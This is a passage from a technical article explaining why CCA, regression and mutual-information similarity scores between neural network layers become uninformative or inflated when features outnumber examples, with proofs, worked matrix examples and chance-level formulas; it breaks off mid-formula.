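# Comparing neural network representations when there are more features than examples

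## What is being compared, and when features outnumber examples

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, its activations, which researchers call the layer's representation of the input. Researchers compare how similarly two layers represent the same inputs, either within one network or across two separately trained networks. Some compare a network's layer with brain recordings. In each case, they record both sets of responses to the same inputs as tables of numbers and pass the two tables to a similarity index, a function that returns a single number, usually between 0 and 1.

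*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) uses similarity scores to test whether networks of the same design learn similar representations from different random starting weights, and to find which layer of one design corresponds to which layer of another. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is about how to tell whether one language model is a disguised copy of another, a task for which several existing methods treat high similarity as evidence of common origin. Both uses assume that unrelated representations get low scores. That assumption can fail in two different ways when a layer has more features than the researcher has inputs.

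### The activation matrix

One representation is an activation matrix X with n rows, one per example (an image, a sentence, a prompt), and p columns, one per feature (such as a neuron). The width of the representation is p. A second representation, Y, has rows for the same n examples but may have a different number of columns.

Row 5 of X and row 5 of Y must come from the same input, but the columns need not match, since neuron 5 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 5 in another. Matching rows can be hard with language models because different models split the same text into different tokens (words or pieces of words), so one sentence may yield 20 rows in one model and 23 in another. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by keeping only the final token of each prompt, which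 gives one row per prompt in every model.

Before computing anything, researchers usually center the matrix, which means subtracting from each column its own mean. Here is a layer with three features, recorded on three inputs, before and after centering:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}3&1&0\\1&3&0\\2&2&3\end{pmatrix}
\;\longrightarrow\;
X=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&-1\\-1&1&-1\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}
$$

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The raw matrix has rank 3. The centered one has rank 2, because its second column is the first with the signs flipped. Centering had to lower the rank here because every centered column sums to zero. The last entry in each column therefore follows from the rest, so n examples allow at most n−1 independent columns. For this layer the limit is 2, no matter how many features are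 added.

The column space is the set of all weighted sums of the columns. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) defines a neuron as the vector of its responses to the n inputs, and a layer as the subspace that its neurons span, which is the column space. In the example, the column space is the plane of all triples that sum to zero. Any other layer with centered rank 2 on these three inputs has the same plane.

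The Gram matrix describes the same data from the side of the examples. It is the n by n matrix of dot products between rows:

$$
K=XX^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1&-2\\-1&3&-2\\-2&-2&4\end{pmatrix}
$$

The Gram matrix K is n × n for n examples, so matrices from layers of different widths have the same size and can be compared directly. K also determines the distance between every pair of examples, since the squared distance between inputs i and j is K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij. The squared distance between the first two inputs is 8, and the squared distance from each of them to the third is 11.

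### Three similarity scores

Now take a second layer, with two features, recorded on the same three inputs and already centered:

$$
Y=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\-3&1\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}
$$

The first two inputs are the closest pair in X but the most distant pair in Y, where the squared distance between them is 36 and each is at squared distance 18 from the third.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for the weighted sum of X's features and the weighted sum of Y's features that correlate most strongly across the examples. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and continues until the smaller representation runs out of directions. Let Q_X and Q_Y be orthonormal bases of the two column spaces (perpendicular vectors of length one that span them). The canonical correlations ρ_i are the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X, and the mean squared canonical correlation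 is

$$
R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i^2=\frac{\lVert Q_Y^{\mathsf T}Q_X\rVert_F^2}{r}
$$

Here r is the smaller of the two ranks, and the squared norm with subscript F is the sum of the squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues divide by the smaller width instead, which equals r when the columns are linearly independent. The score measures how much the two column spaces overlap. Raghu and colleagues use a variant, SVCCA, which first discards the directions of least variance, typically keeping enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, and then averages the correlations without squaring them.

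Linear regression is less symmetrical. Fit every feature of X as a weighted sum of Y's features, and record the share of X's total variance that the fit explains:

$$
R^2_{\mathrm{LR}}=1-\frac{\min_B\lVert X-YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}=\frac{\lVert Q_Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}
$$

The score measures how well someone who has Y could reconstruct X, and swapping the two generally changes it.

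Linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA) works on Gram matrices. With K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, both from centered data,

$$
\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}
$$

Linear CKA measures whether pairs of examples with large dot products in one representation also have large dot products in the other. Statisticians have known the same quantity as the RV coefficient since the 1970s. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA and CCA both add up the squared overlaps between the principal directions of X and those of Y. CCA counts every overlap equally, whereas linear CKA weights each one by the variance along the two directions, so the large principal components dominate.

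For the two small layers, mean squared CCA and the regression R² are both 1, the value for perfect agreement, because the layers span the same plane. But the layers differ in which inputs are close together. Linear CKA is 108/√(52 × 360), or about 0.79.

### What a score ignores

A similarity index is invariant to a class of transformations if applying them to a representation leaves the score unchanged. Two classes matter here.

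An invertible linear map replaces X with XA, where A is any p by p matrix that has an inverse. It can stretch one feature tenfold, shrink another, and mix them all. Such a map can change the distances between examples, but it preserves the column space because the old and new columns are weighted sums of each other. CCA depends only on column spaces, so its result stays the same when either representation is transformed this way. The regression result stays the same when Y, the predictor, is transformed, but can change when X is, because stretching a feature of X gives it a larger share of the variance to explain.

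Rotations are a much smaller class. They replace X by XU, where UUᵀ is the identity matrix, and here they include reflections and reorderings of the neurons. Since XU(XU)ᵀ = XXᵀ, a rotation preserves the Gram matrix and therefore all distances between examples. Rotations don't change any of the three scores. Changing the overall scale doesn't change linear CKA either, but stretching a single feature usually does.

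### Where features outnumber examples

One might expect wide layers and small samples to be an odd corner case. They are in fact common.

Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, apply the same filters at every position of an image, and each filter produces one channel of output. Flattening a layer treats every channel at every position as a separate feature, which makes the layer very wide. The smallest network that Kornblith and colleagues describe has 16 channels in its first layers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, that gives 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 features, more than the 10,000 test images. Their larger networks start with 96 channels, or 98,304 features, nearly twice the 50,000 training images. A score that requires n to exceed p would then need more images than the network was trained on, which Kornblith and colleagues reasonably find unnatural.

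In comparisons of language models, features usually outnumber examples because the set of prompts is small. Tang and colleagues, following an earlier fingerprinting method, compare models on 200 questions, with one row per question. One of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, has layers 4,096 features wide, about 20 times the number of rows. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, average the tokens of each sentence into a single row, and in one experiment compare models on 150 sentences and on groups of 50. Their main score correlates distances between sentences, so it is not one of the three above, but their data also have more features than examples.

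A single study can also include both cases. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compares 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. The ratio of features to examples runs from 0.19 to 8, so the small models have fewer features than examples and the large ones have many more. Any effect of that ratio on the similarity score will look like an effect of model size.

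Brain recordings tend to have more features than examples, because each stimulus takes laboratory time while a scanner returns many measurements at once. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compares image networks with brain responses to 720 images in functional MRI and 1,854 in magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields outside the head.

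Some comparisons have many more examples than features. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports scores from 25,000 samples on layers 1,024 and 2,048 wide. Such a margin requires narrow layers and many inputs.

### Counting tokens or image positions as examples

A convolutional layer processes an image at many positions, and a language model processes a sentence as many tokens, so a tempting way to get more rows is to count each position or token as an example.

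When Raghu and colleagues compare a convolutional layer with another version of itself, such as one trained from a different random start, they treat each channel as a feature and each position in every image as a row. The 10,000 by 16,384 matrix from the last section then has 10.24 million rows and 16 columns, so examples far outnumber features. They do not recommend this for comparing different layers, because a position in one layer may not correspond to the same patch of the image as a position in another. For those comparisons they flatten each image's activations into a single row, and features again outnumber examples. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, instead average each channel over all positions. This keeps one row per image and reduces the number of columns to the number of channels, but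 it discards information about where in the image anything happened. For text, Kornblith and colleagues compared translation networks on 75,804 tokens, which came from only 3,000 sentences.

The row count alone overstates how much data the researcher has, because those 75,804 rows are not independent. Neighboring positions cover overlapping patches, and the tokens of a sentence share their context. If every row of X and Y were copied a hundred times, the ranks and all three scores would stay the same, including whatever part of the scores was due to chance. Real tokens fall somewhere between exact copies and fresh examples, and how much they add depends on how similar they are to each other.

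Dependence among rows also complicates the statistical checks. Gröger and colleagues estimate chance similarity by shuffling how the rows of X are paired with the rows of Y. The method's guarantees assume that when X and Y are unrelated, every pairing of their rows is equally likely. Clustered rows break this assumption, and Gröger and colleagues say that such data need restricted shuffles that preserve the clusters.

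Taking tokens as rows also gives a long sentence more weight than a short one, so the score describes a different population of inputs. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point that CKA computed on independent samples from one task distribution converges to that distribution's score. With biased sampling, it converges to the score of a reweighted representation, and a larger sample does not remove the bias.

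### A score that cannot vary, and a score with a high starting point

In the example with three inputs, mean squared CCA and the regression R² between X and Y were both 1. Shuffling the rows of Y pairs inputs in one layer with the wrong inputs in the other, yet both scores stay at 1. They would be 1 for any second layer of centered rank 2, because centering three examples leaves only two dimensions, and any such layer spans both. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that once the width reaches the number of examples, an index that ignores invertible linear maps gives every full-rank representation the same score. Correcting the score afterwards cannot help, because it contains no information about the pairing. A meaningful comparison requires more examples, fewer features, or a different index.

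For CCA that one score is 1, which a researcher could easily mistake for real agreement. According to notebook.community's CCA tutorial, *001 Introduction*, if there are only as many datapoints as neurons, CCA will likely find combinations of neurons that correlate well on the small sample but not on a larger one.

Linear CKA changes with how the rows of X and Y are paired. Of the six possible pairings, two give 0.79, including the true one, and the other four give 0.92. The average over all six is 0.88, so the true pairing scores lower than random pairing does on average, even though 0.79 sounds like substantial agreement. Chance scores can also be high at realistic sizes. Tang and colleagues obtained a CKA of 0.976 between two unrelated random matrices with 200 rows and 8,192 columns. When features outnumber examples, the score still contains information about the pairing, but interpreting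 it requires knowing the chance level, which depends on the numbers of features and examples.

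## The theorem: why some measures give every wide representation the same score

In the example with three inputs, CCA and regression gave a perfect score to any pair of layers with centered rank 2. Theorem 1 of Kornblith and colleagues extends this to every similarity index that is unchanged by invertible linear maps. The proof is a few lines of linear algebra.

### The statement

Take two activation matrices X and Y, each with n rows and p columns, and each of rank n. Let s be a similarity index that does not change when an invertible linear map acts on its first argument. That is, for every p by p matrix A of rank p and every comparison matrix Z,

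$$
s(XA,Z)=s(X,Z)
$$

Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

In the theorem, X and Y are each compared with a fixed layer Z, not with each other, and both get the same score. If Z also has p columns and rank n, we can substitute Z for Y, which gives s(X, Z) = s(Z, Z). Every wide, full-rank layer then scores as high against Z as Z does against itself, and that score is 1 for any index that gives identical layers a 1.

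The rank condition requires p to be at least n, since a matrix cannot have more independent rows than it has columns. The widths must be equal because A is square, so multiplying by it cannot change the number of columns.

### The proof

It is enough to find an invertible A with XA = Y, because then s(Y, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z).

If p = n, then X is square and invertible, and A = X⁻¹Y works. If p > n, X has no inverse, so Kornblith and colleagues add rows to it until it does. The null space of X is the set of vectors v with Xv = 0, in other words the directions in feature space that are perpendicular to every row of X. It has dimension p − n. Write a basis of the null space as the rows of a matrix N_X, do the same for Y, and stack the pieces:

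$$
X'=\begin{pmatrix}X\\N_X\end{pmatrix},\qquad
Y'=\begin{pmatrix}Y\\N_Y\end{pmatrix}
$$

Both stacked matrices are p by p. The rows of X are linearly independent because X has rank n. The rows of N_X are independent because they form a basis, and each of them is perpendicular to all the rows of X. So all p rows of X′ are independent and X′ has an inverse. The same goes for Y′. Now set

$$
A=X'^{-1}Y'
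$$

A is invertible because it is a product of invertible matrices. Multiplying A on the left by X′ gives X′A = Y′, and the top n rows of that equation are XA = Y.

Here is a small case with two inputs and three features:

$$
X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad N_X=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad N_Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}
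$$

X′ is the identity matrix, so A equals Y′, which has determinant 3 and is therefore invertible. Multiplying X by A gives the first two rows of A, which are Y.

The construction doesn't require corresponding rows of X and Y to come from the same input. Even if Y contained random numbers, some A would still map X onto it exactly.

### Centered data never reach rank n

Kornblith and colleagues assume that the columns are centered, which limits the rank to n − 1. The theorem requires rank n, so, read strictly, it never applies to the data it is meant for, though this is easy to fix.

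Suppose X and Y are centered and both have rank n − 1. Let X₀ and Y₀ be X and Y without their last rows. In a centered matrix the last row is minus the sum of the other rows, so deleting it does not lower the rank. X₀ and Y₀ therefore have n − 1 rows and rank n − 1, and the proof above gives an invertible A with X₀A = Y₀. The last row of XA is minus the sum of the rows of X₀A. Since X₀A = Y₀, this is also the last row of Y, so XA = Y.

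For centered data, the threshold is therefore p ≥ n − 1, one lower than the p ≥ n that Kornblith and colleagues give. A representation that wide can have rank n − 1 but does not have to.

This also has a geometric explanation. Just as the triples that sum to zero form a plane, the vectors of n numbers that sum to zero form the zero-sum space, which has dimension n − 1. The columns of a centered layer of rank n − 1 span this space. Any two such layers therefore have the same column space, so the columns of either one are weighted sums of the columns of the other.

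In *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, Karakasis and Saad (2026) make the same count for kernel CCA, which first expands each input into a very large set of nonlinear features. With the widely used Gaussian kernel, any n distinct inputs give n independent directions, and centering removes one. Kernel CCA with this kernel is therefore past the threshold on every dataset, and without a penalty on large weights, all its canonical correlations equal 1.

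### A worked example

Take three inputs and two features per layer, so that p = n − 1 exactly:

$$
X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&-1\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}
$$

Both layers are centered and have rank 2. The top two rows of X form the identity matrix, so A must equal the top two rows of Y. Its determinant is −3, so it is invertible. The third row of X also maps correctly, since (−1, −1) times A is (−2, −1), the third row of Y.

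We can invert the map to write X's features in terms of Y's. X's first feature is one third of the sum of Y's two features, and X's second is two thirds of Y's first feature minus one third of Y's second. Every weighted sum of X's features therefore equals a weighted sum of Y's features and correlates perfectly with it, so both canonical correlations are 1.

The geometry of the two layers is different, however. In X the squared distance between inputs 1 and 2 is 2, and input 3 is at squared distance 5 from each of them. In Y, input 2 is at squared distance 9 from both of the others, which are at squared distance 18 from each other. Linear CKA reflects the difference:

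$$
\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)
=\frac{27}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{90}}=0.9
$$

If we swap rows 2 and 3 of Y, two of the inputs are paired with each other's representations. Both canonical correlations are still 1, because a different A maps X to the new matrix, but linear CKA falls to 0.6.

### What CCA and regression return past the threshold

The same calculation works for any n. Past the threshold, the orthonormal bases Q_X and Q_Y both span the zero-sum space, so Q_YᵀQ_X is a square matrix that rotates one basis into the other. All the singular values of a rotation are 1, so the canonical correlations, their mean and their mean square are all 1.

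In the regression of X on Y, the fitted values are the projection of X's columns onto the column space of Y. Past the threshold, that space contains every centered column, so the projection leaves X unchanged, the residuals are zero, and R² is 1. This is the in-sample R², computed on the same examples used to fit the regression.

Statisticians knew about this problem in CCA well before anyone applied it to neural networks. Karakasis and Saad describe work by Leurgans, Moyeed and Silverman on data in which each observation is a curve. With finitely many curves and no penalty on rough solutions, every sample canonical correlation is 1, whatever the true correlations are. According to *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023), sample correlations that all equal 1 carry no information about the population.

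An index can also give every wide representation a score of 1 without having that invariance. Projection-weighted CCA, which Morcos and colleagues introduced, averages the canonical correlations with weights that depend on the features of X, so stretching a feature changes the weights and can change the score. But if all the correlations are 1, their average is 1 for any choice of weights.

The constant does not have to be 1. Suppose a researcher adds up the squared canonical correlations and divides by the width of the layers instead of their rank. Past the threshold the sum is n − 1, so the score is (n − 1)/p. With 200 prompts, every pair of full-rank layers 4,096 features wide would score 199/4,096, or about 0.049, and every such pair twice as wide would score about 0.024. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that wider models have less in common, but the scores depend only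 on n and p. Kornblith and colleagues describe their result as covering any representation at least as wide as the dataset, but because the theorem requires equal widths, it guarantees one constant for each width. To get a single constant across widths, the index must also depend only on the column space, as CCA does when one divides by the rank.

### One wide layer is enough

The theorem requires invariance in only one argument, and it places no condition on Z, which can be as narrow as you like. Wells, Thurimella and Bacallado (2024), in *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis*, give a short argument for why a single wide layer ruins CCA. If Y has full row rank, then for any weights u on the features of X there are weights v on the features of Y with Yv = Xu. The two weighted sums are the same list of numbers, so their correlation is 1. (Wells and colleagues also assume centered data,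 so "full row rank" again has to mean rank n − 1.)

The regression score is invariant to invertible maps of the predictor but not of the target, so it is the same for every wide layer only when the wide layer is the predictor. For example, take a narrow layer with a single feature, z = (1, −1, 0), and the two wide layers X and Y from the worked example. Predicting z from either wide layer gives an R² of 1, but z explains 25% of the variance of X and 37.5% of the variance of Y.

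In the table, "wide" means that the layer has centered rank n − 1, and "narrow" means that its rank is lower.

| Measure | X wide, Y narrow | X narrow, Y wide | Both wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In-sample R², predicting X from Y | depends on the data | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | depends on the data | depends on the data | depends on the data |

In the common case where a small model is compared with a large one, CCA fails as soon as the large model crosses the threshold, even if the small one has far fewer features than there are examples. When both layers are narrow, CCA and regression scores can vary again, although chance still inflates them.

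### Why rotations leave something to compare

The orbit of a matrix X under a class of maps is the set of matrices that those maps can turn X into. An invariant index has the same value everywhere on an orbit, so it can distinguish two matrices only if they are in different orbits, and the number of orbits limits how much it can measure.

The proof above shows that all centered n by p matrices of rank n − 1 form a single orbit under invertible linear maps, so a measure invariant to those maps gives them all the same score. Under rotations there are infinitely many orbits, each identified by its Gram matrix. Rotations preserve the Gram matrix, and two matrices of the same width with the same Gram matrix always differ by a rotation. *Scalars are universal* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2021) uses this classical result, the First Fundamental Theorem for the orthogonal group, to build networks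 that respect physical symmetries. Its proof reconstructs the original vectors from their dot products, up to a rotation, so any function unchanged by rotations must depend on the dot products alone. Applying this to each layer in turn shows that a rotation-invariant similarity index, such as linear CKA, is a function of the two Gram matrices.

For 200 examples, the centered Gram matrix contains the same information as the 19,900 distances between pairs of examples, and adding features never reduces that number. An index that is unchanged by all invertible maps, however, can compare only column spaces. Specifying a p-dimensional subspace of the 199-dimensional zero-sum space takes p(199 − p) numbers, which is 9,900 at p = 100, 198 at p = 198, and zero at p = 199, where the subspace is the whole space.

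Preprocessing can accidentally remove the information in the Gram matrix. Kornblith and colleagues show that replacing X with an orthonormal basis Q_X turns any rotation-invariant index into one that ignores all invertible maps. Researchers often do the equivalent by whitening, which rescales the principal components so that they all have the same variance. Past the threshold, whitening gives every layer the same Gram matrix up to scale, with one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. Linear CKA between two whitened wide layers is then always 1. Between a whitened wide layer and a whitened narrow layer of rank r, it is √(r/(n − 1)) whatever the wide layer's features are, or about 0.50 for a rank of 50 and 200 examples.

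### Mutual information has no threshold

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It picks up nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones, but it doesn't avoid the problem, because it is invariant to even more transformations. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) explains that the mutual information between two variables stays the same when any invertible function, linear or not, is applied to either one.

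The more maps an index is invariant to, the fewer orbits remain. Some invertible function carries any n distinct points to any other n distinct points, even on a line, so this holds for a layer with one neuron as well as for a layer with thousands. Suppose we pick one of n inputs at random, and both layers give every input a different activation. The activation in one layer identifies the input, which determines the activation in the other layer. Knowing one activation therefore removes all uncertainty about the other, and the mutual information is log₂ n bits. For 4,096 inputs, that is 12 bits for any two such layers, however their rows are paired.

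Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the related quantity that compares a layer with the network's input. They show that if the network has no internal randomness and its activation function is strictly increasing, this quantity is infinite when the inputs vary continuously. When the inputs come from a finite dataset, it equals the entropy of the dataset for almost any setting of the weights. A footnote in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) extends the finite case to a layer with a single neuron. Activation functions that send different inputs to the same value, such as those that replace negative numbers with zero, can lower the score. It then depends only on which inputs have become identical, not on the distances between the rest.

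Earlier studies had nonetheless plotted mutual information rising and falling during training. Goldfeld and colleagues trace these changes to binning, which means rounding each neuron's output to one of a few intervals before computing the score. Activations that fall into the same bins count as equal, so the estimate drops when the activations for different inputs cluster together. On a dataset of 4,096 inputs, the curves flattened toward the constant as the bins shrank. Binning made the score informative by removing its invariance, since whether two activations share a bin depends on how far apart they are.

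Kornblith and colleagues reject mutual information for comparing representations for a similar reason. They point out that the mutual information between any two layers of a fully invertible network equals the entropy of the input.

### Where the theorem stops

A score of 1 past the threshold is not evidence that two networks are alike. *Sparse Kernel Canonical Correlation Analysis via ℓ1-regularization* (2017) makes this point about kernel CCA, where the correlations are 1 even for variables that share no information. The equation XA = Y holds only for the n recorded inputs, which A was constructed to fit, so it does not show that one network could replace the other after a linear adjustment.

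The theorem also does not apply to layers whose rank is below n − 1. If a linear map computes a layer's 4,096 features from 64 numbers, the layer's rank is at most 64. With 200 inputs, two such layers can have different column spaces, and CCA can give them a score below 1. When inputs repeat, the rank needed for a score of 1 depends on the number of distinct inputs. If only 150 of 200 prompts are distinct, the centered rank cannot exceed 149, but any two layers that reach 149 have the same column space, so CCA again returns 1. Rounding errors can also hide a low rank, because they add tiny variations in new directions, and CCA gives those directions the same weight as any others.

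Some indexes are only approximately invariant. SVCCA discards low-variance directions, and an invertible map can change which ones. Ridge CCA penalizes large weights, which makes the scale of the features matter, so its score can vary. Under one of the normalizations that Kornblith and colleagues consider, ridge CCA moves from CCA to linear CKA as the penalty strength κ grows. In the worked example, the score is 1 without a penalty, 0.985 at κ = 1 and 0.93 at κ = 10, and it approaches 0.9 as κ grows further.

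However, a penalty can bring the score below 1 without making it informative. Karakasis and Saad examine penalized kernel CCA with a Gaussian kernel so narrow that every input resembles only itself. With penalty λ, the correlation is then 1/(1 + λ) for any data. A penalty of 1 gives 0.5, which looks like moderate similarity but is as uninformative as a score of 1. They conclude that a reported value is informative only when compared with the value that the same settings give for unrelated data.

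The theorem applies to scores computed on the examples used for fitting. The tutorial *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018) warns that canonical correlations from training data are a poor guide to how the solution would perform on other data. Testing on new inputs can reveal the difference. Suppose a fourth input in the worked example has activation (1, 1) in X after we subtract the same column means as before. The map A predicts (2, 1) in Y, but the second network may well produce something else.

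When p is larger than n − 1, many maps fit the original examples perfectly but give different predictions for the new one. Software usually picks the map with the smallest weights, a choice that depends on how the features are scaled, so the held-out score is no longer invariant. If the fitting rule were invariant, the held-out score would be an invariant index on the combined training and test rows, so the theorem would apply once the layers were wide enough to have full rank on those rows.

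## Chance similarity in CCA and regression below the threshold

A layer with 150 features recorded on 200 inputs is below the threshold, so CCA can give it a score below 1. That score can still be misleading, because the average score of unrelated layers rises linearly with width. The theorem describes the point where that average reaches 1.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the widths of X and Y, with p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ n − 1. Suppose neither layer has redundant columns, so each layer's width equals its rank after centering.

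### The average overlap of unrelated layers

After centering, each column of both layers sums to zero, so all the columns lie in the same space of n − 1 dimensions. If a unit vector q in X's column space is projected onto Y's column space, the squared length of the projection is the share of q's variance that a weighted sum of Y's features can reproduce.

Suppose Y is unrelated to X, so its column space is randomly oriented. Choose n − 1 perpendicular axes for the zero-sum space, with the first p₂ spanning Y's column space. The squared coordinates of q along these axes add up to 1. By symmetry, each squared coordinate is 1/(n − 1) on average, so the first p₂ of them add up to p₂/(n − 1) on average.

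The sum of the squared canonical correlations adds up this quantity over the p₁ vectors in an orthonormal basis of X:

$$
\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Q_Y^{\mathsf T}Q_X\rVert_F^2=\frac{p_1p_2}{n-1},
\qquad
\mathbb{E}\,R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{p_2}{n-1}
$$

The width of the narrower layer cancels out, so it does not affect the chance level. With 200 prompts, a layer of 100 features has a chance level of 100/199, or about 0.50, against any unrelated layer with 1 to 100 features.

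Regression of X on Y has the same chance level, because the argument for q applies to each column of X. On average, Y explains a share p₂/(n − 1) of each column's squared length, and therefore the same share of X's total variance. When X predicts Y instead, the chance level is p₁/(n − 1). With 1,001 inputs and widths of 50 and 400, the wide layer explains 40% of the variance of an unrelated narrow layer, while the narrow layer explains only 5% of the variance of the wide one. Someone could take this difference as evidence that the large network contains what the small one has learned but not the reverse, even though noise alone produces it.

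The average score doesn't depend on the assumption of a random direction. If we shuffle the rows of Y in every possible way and average the scores, the result is exactly p₂/(n − 1) for any two datasets. This follows from averaging Y's projection matrix over all the shuffles. The averaged matrix treats all examples alike, so it has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. Its diagonal sums to p₂, and it sends the all-ones vector to zero because Y is centered. The only matrix with these properties is p₂/(n − 1) times the matrix that centers a column.

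The three-input example from the last section shows this. The one-feature layer z = (1, −1, 0) explained 25% of the variance of X, whose rows were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Of the six orderings of z's entries, two explain 25% and four explain 62.5%. The average is 50%, which is 1/(3 − 1).

### Rank matters, variance does not

The chance level depends on how many independent directions a layer has, not on how much variance lies along each. For Gaussian data, Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024) prove in *Canonical Correlation Analysis* that the whole distribution of the canonical correlations between two independent datasets does not depend on the two covariance matrices, as long as neither is degenerate. Their proof uses the invariance from the last section, since an invertible linear map can turn any such covariance matrix into the identity.

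A layer in which one of 300 features carries 99.9% of the variance has the same chance level as a layer with 300 equally active neurons, because the other 299 features count as much as the dominant one.

The average regression score doesn't depend on the spread of variance either, although its scatter does. If X has a single feature, the score between independent Gaussian layers follows a Beta distribution. With 501 examples and 50 predicting features, its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 0.02. When many directions of X share the variance, their fluctuations partly cancel, so the scatter is smaller.

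The chance level depends on whether the examples are independent. For a layer 1,000 features wide, Kornblith and colleagues' 75,804 tokens give a chance level of 0.013 if we count every token as an independent example. If all the tokens in a sentence had identical activations, there would be only 3,000 independent examples, one per sentence, and the chance level would be about 0.33. Shuffling individual tokens would give an average of 0.013 in either case, so it would not show which chance level applies.

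### Correlations that have to equal 1

Two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space share at least a line, because 2 + 2 exceeds 3 by one. More generally, two subspaces of dimensions p₁ and p₂ inside a space of dimension n − 1 share at least p₁ + p₂ − (n − 1) dimensions when this number is positive. Any vector in the shared part is a weighted sum of X's features and also of Y's, so it gives a canonical correlation of exactly 1. Bykhovskaya and Gorin note the same count.

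Suppose two layers each have 300 features of pure noise, measured on 501 examples. The zero-sum space has 500 dimensions, so at least 300 + 300 − 500 = 100 of the 300 canonical correlations are exactly 1. The chance level of the mean squared correlation is 300/500 = 0.6, so the squared correlations sum to 180 on average. The perfect correlations contribute 100 of this, which leaves a mean square of 0.4 for the other 200.

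Both layers are far below the threshold of 500 features. Perfect correlations appear once the two widths add up to more than n − 1, which for layers of equal width happens when each reaches half the threshold.

These perfect correlations also break Bartlett's test, a classical significance test that estimates how many canonical correlations are larger than chance would produce. Morcos and colleagues describe the test but don't use it because its step-by-step procedure takes too much computation. At each step, the test statistic contains the logarithm of the product of 1 − ρ² over the correlations not yet accepted as real. A single correlation of 1 makes the product zero and the statistic infinite. In the case with 501 examples, at least 100 correlations would come out as significant, although none reflects a real relationship.

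### How large the largest correlation gets

When the two widths add up to less than n − 1, no correlation has to be perfect, but the largest can still be high by chance. Researchers often look at the top few correlations because they believe these show what two layers share, so the chance level of those correlations has to be calculated separately.

Write c₁ = p₁/(n − 1) and c₂ = p₂/(n − 1), and let the widths and the number of examples grow together with these ratios fixed. The histogram of squared canonical correlations between independent datasets then settles into a fixed shape, known as the Wachter distribution after a 1980 paper by Wachter. Its upper edge is

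$$
\lambda_+=\left(\sqrt{c_1(1-c_2)}+\sqrt{c_2(1-c_1)}\right)^2
$$

and a minus sign in place of the plus gives the lower edge. Bykhovskaya and Gorin state the result for Gaussian data. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* gives a version for independent entries of any distribution whose extreme values are rare enough, the condition being a bounded moment slightly above the fourth.

For layers of equal width, the upper edge simplifies to 4c(1 − c). At ten examples per feature, c is 0.1, the edge is 0.36, and the largest correlation between two independent datasets is about 0.6. This correlation varies little between samples. With 100 features in each layer and 1,000 examples, Bykhovskaya and Gorin's theorem on the largest correlation implies that it will be about 0.59, give or take 0.01. Reducing the largest correlation to 0.1 takes about 400 examples per feature.

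The correlations can be even higher when the layers have unequal widths. Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulated two independent sets of noise features, one with 100 features and the other with 150, on 500 examples. The formula gives squared correlations between 0.013 and 0.75, so the largest correlation is about 0.86, although every true correlation is zero. Bykhovskaya and Gorin warn that in high dimensions, squared correlations well above zero do not imply that two datasets are dependent.

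The same shape appears in real data. Bykhovskaya and Gorin plot the squared correlations between ten years of weekly returns for 80 cyclical and 80 defensive stocks. The histogram closely follows Wachter's curve, and they interpret only the correlations to the right of its upper edge as signals. With roughly 520 weeks, that edge corresponds to a correlation of about 0.72, so a correlation of 0.7 would not be evidence of a shared factor.

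### Averages without squaring

Raghu and colleagues average the correlations themselves, without squaring them. Since a correlation between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, this raises the chance level, and by a surprising amount. For two layers of equal width with c at most 1/2, integrating Wachter's density gives a mean correlation of

$$
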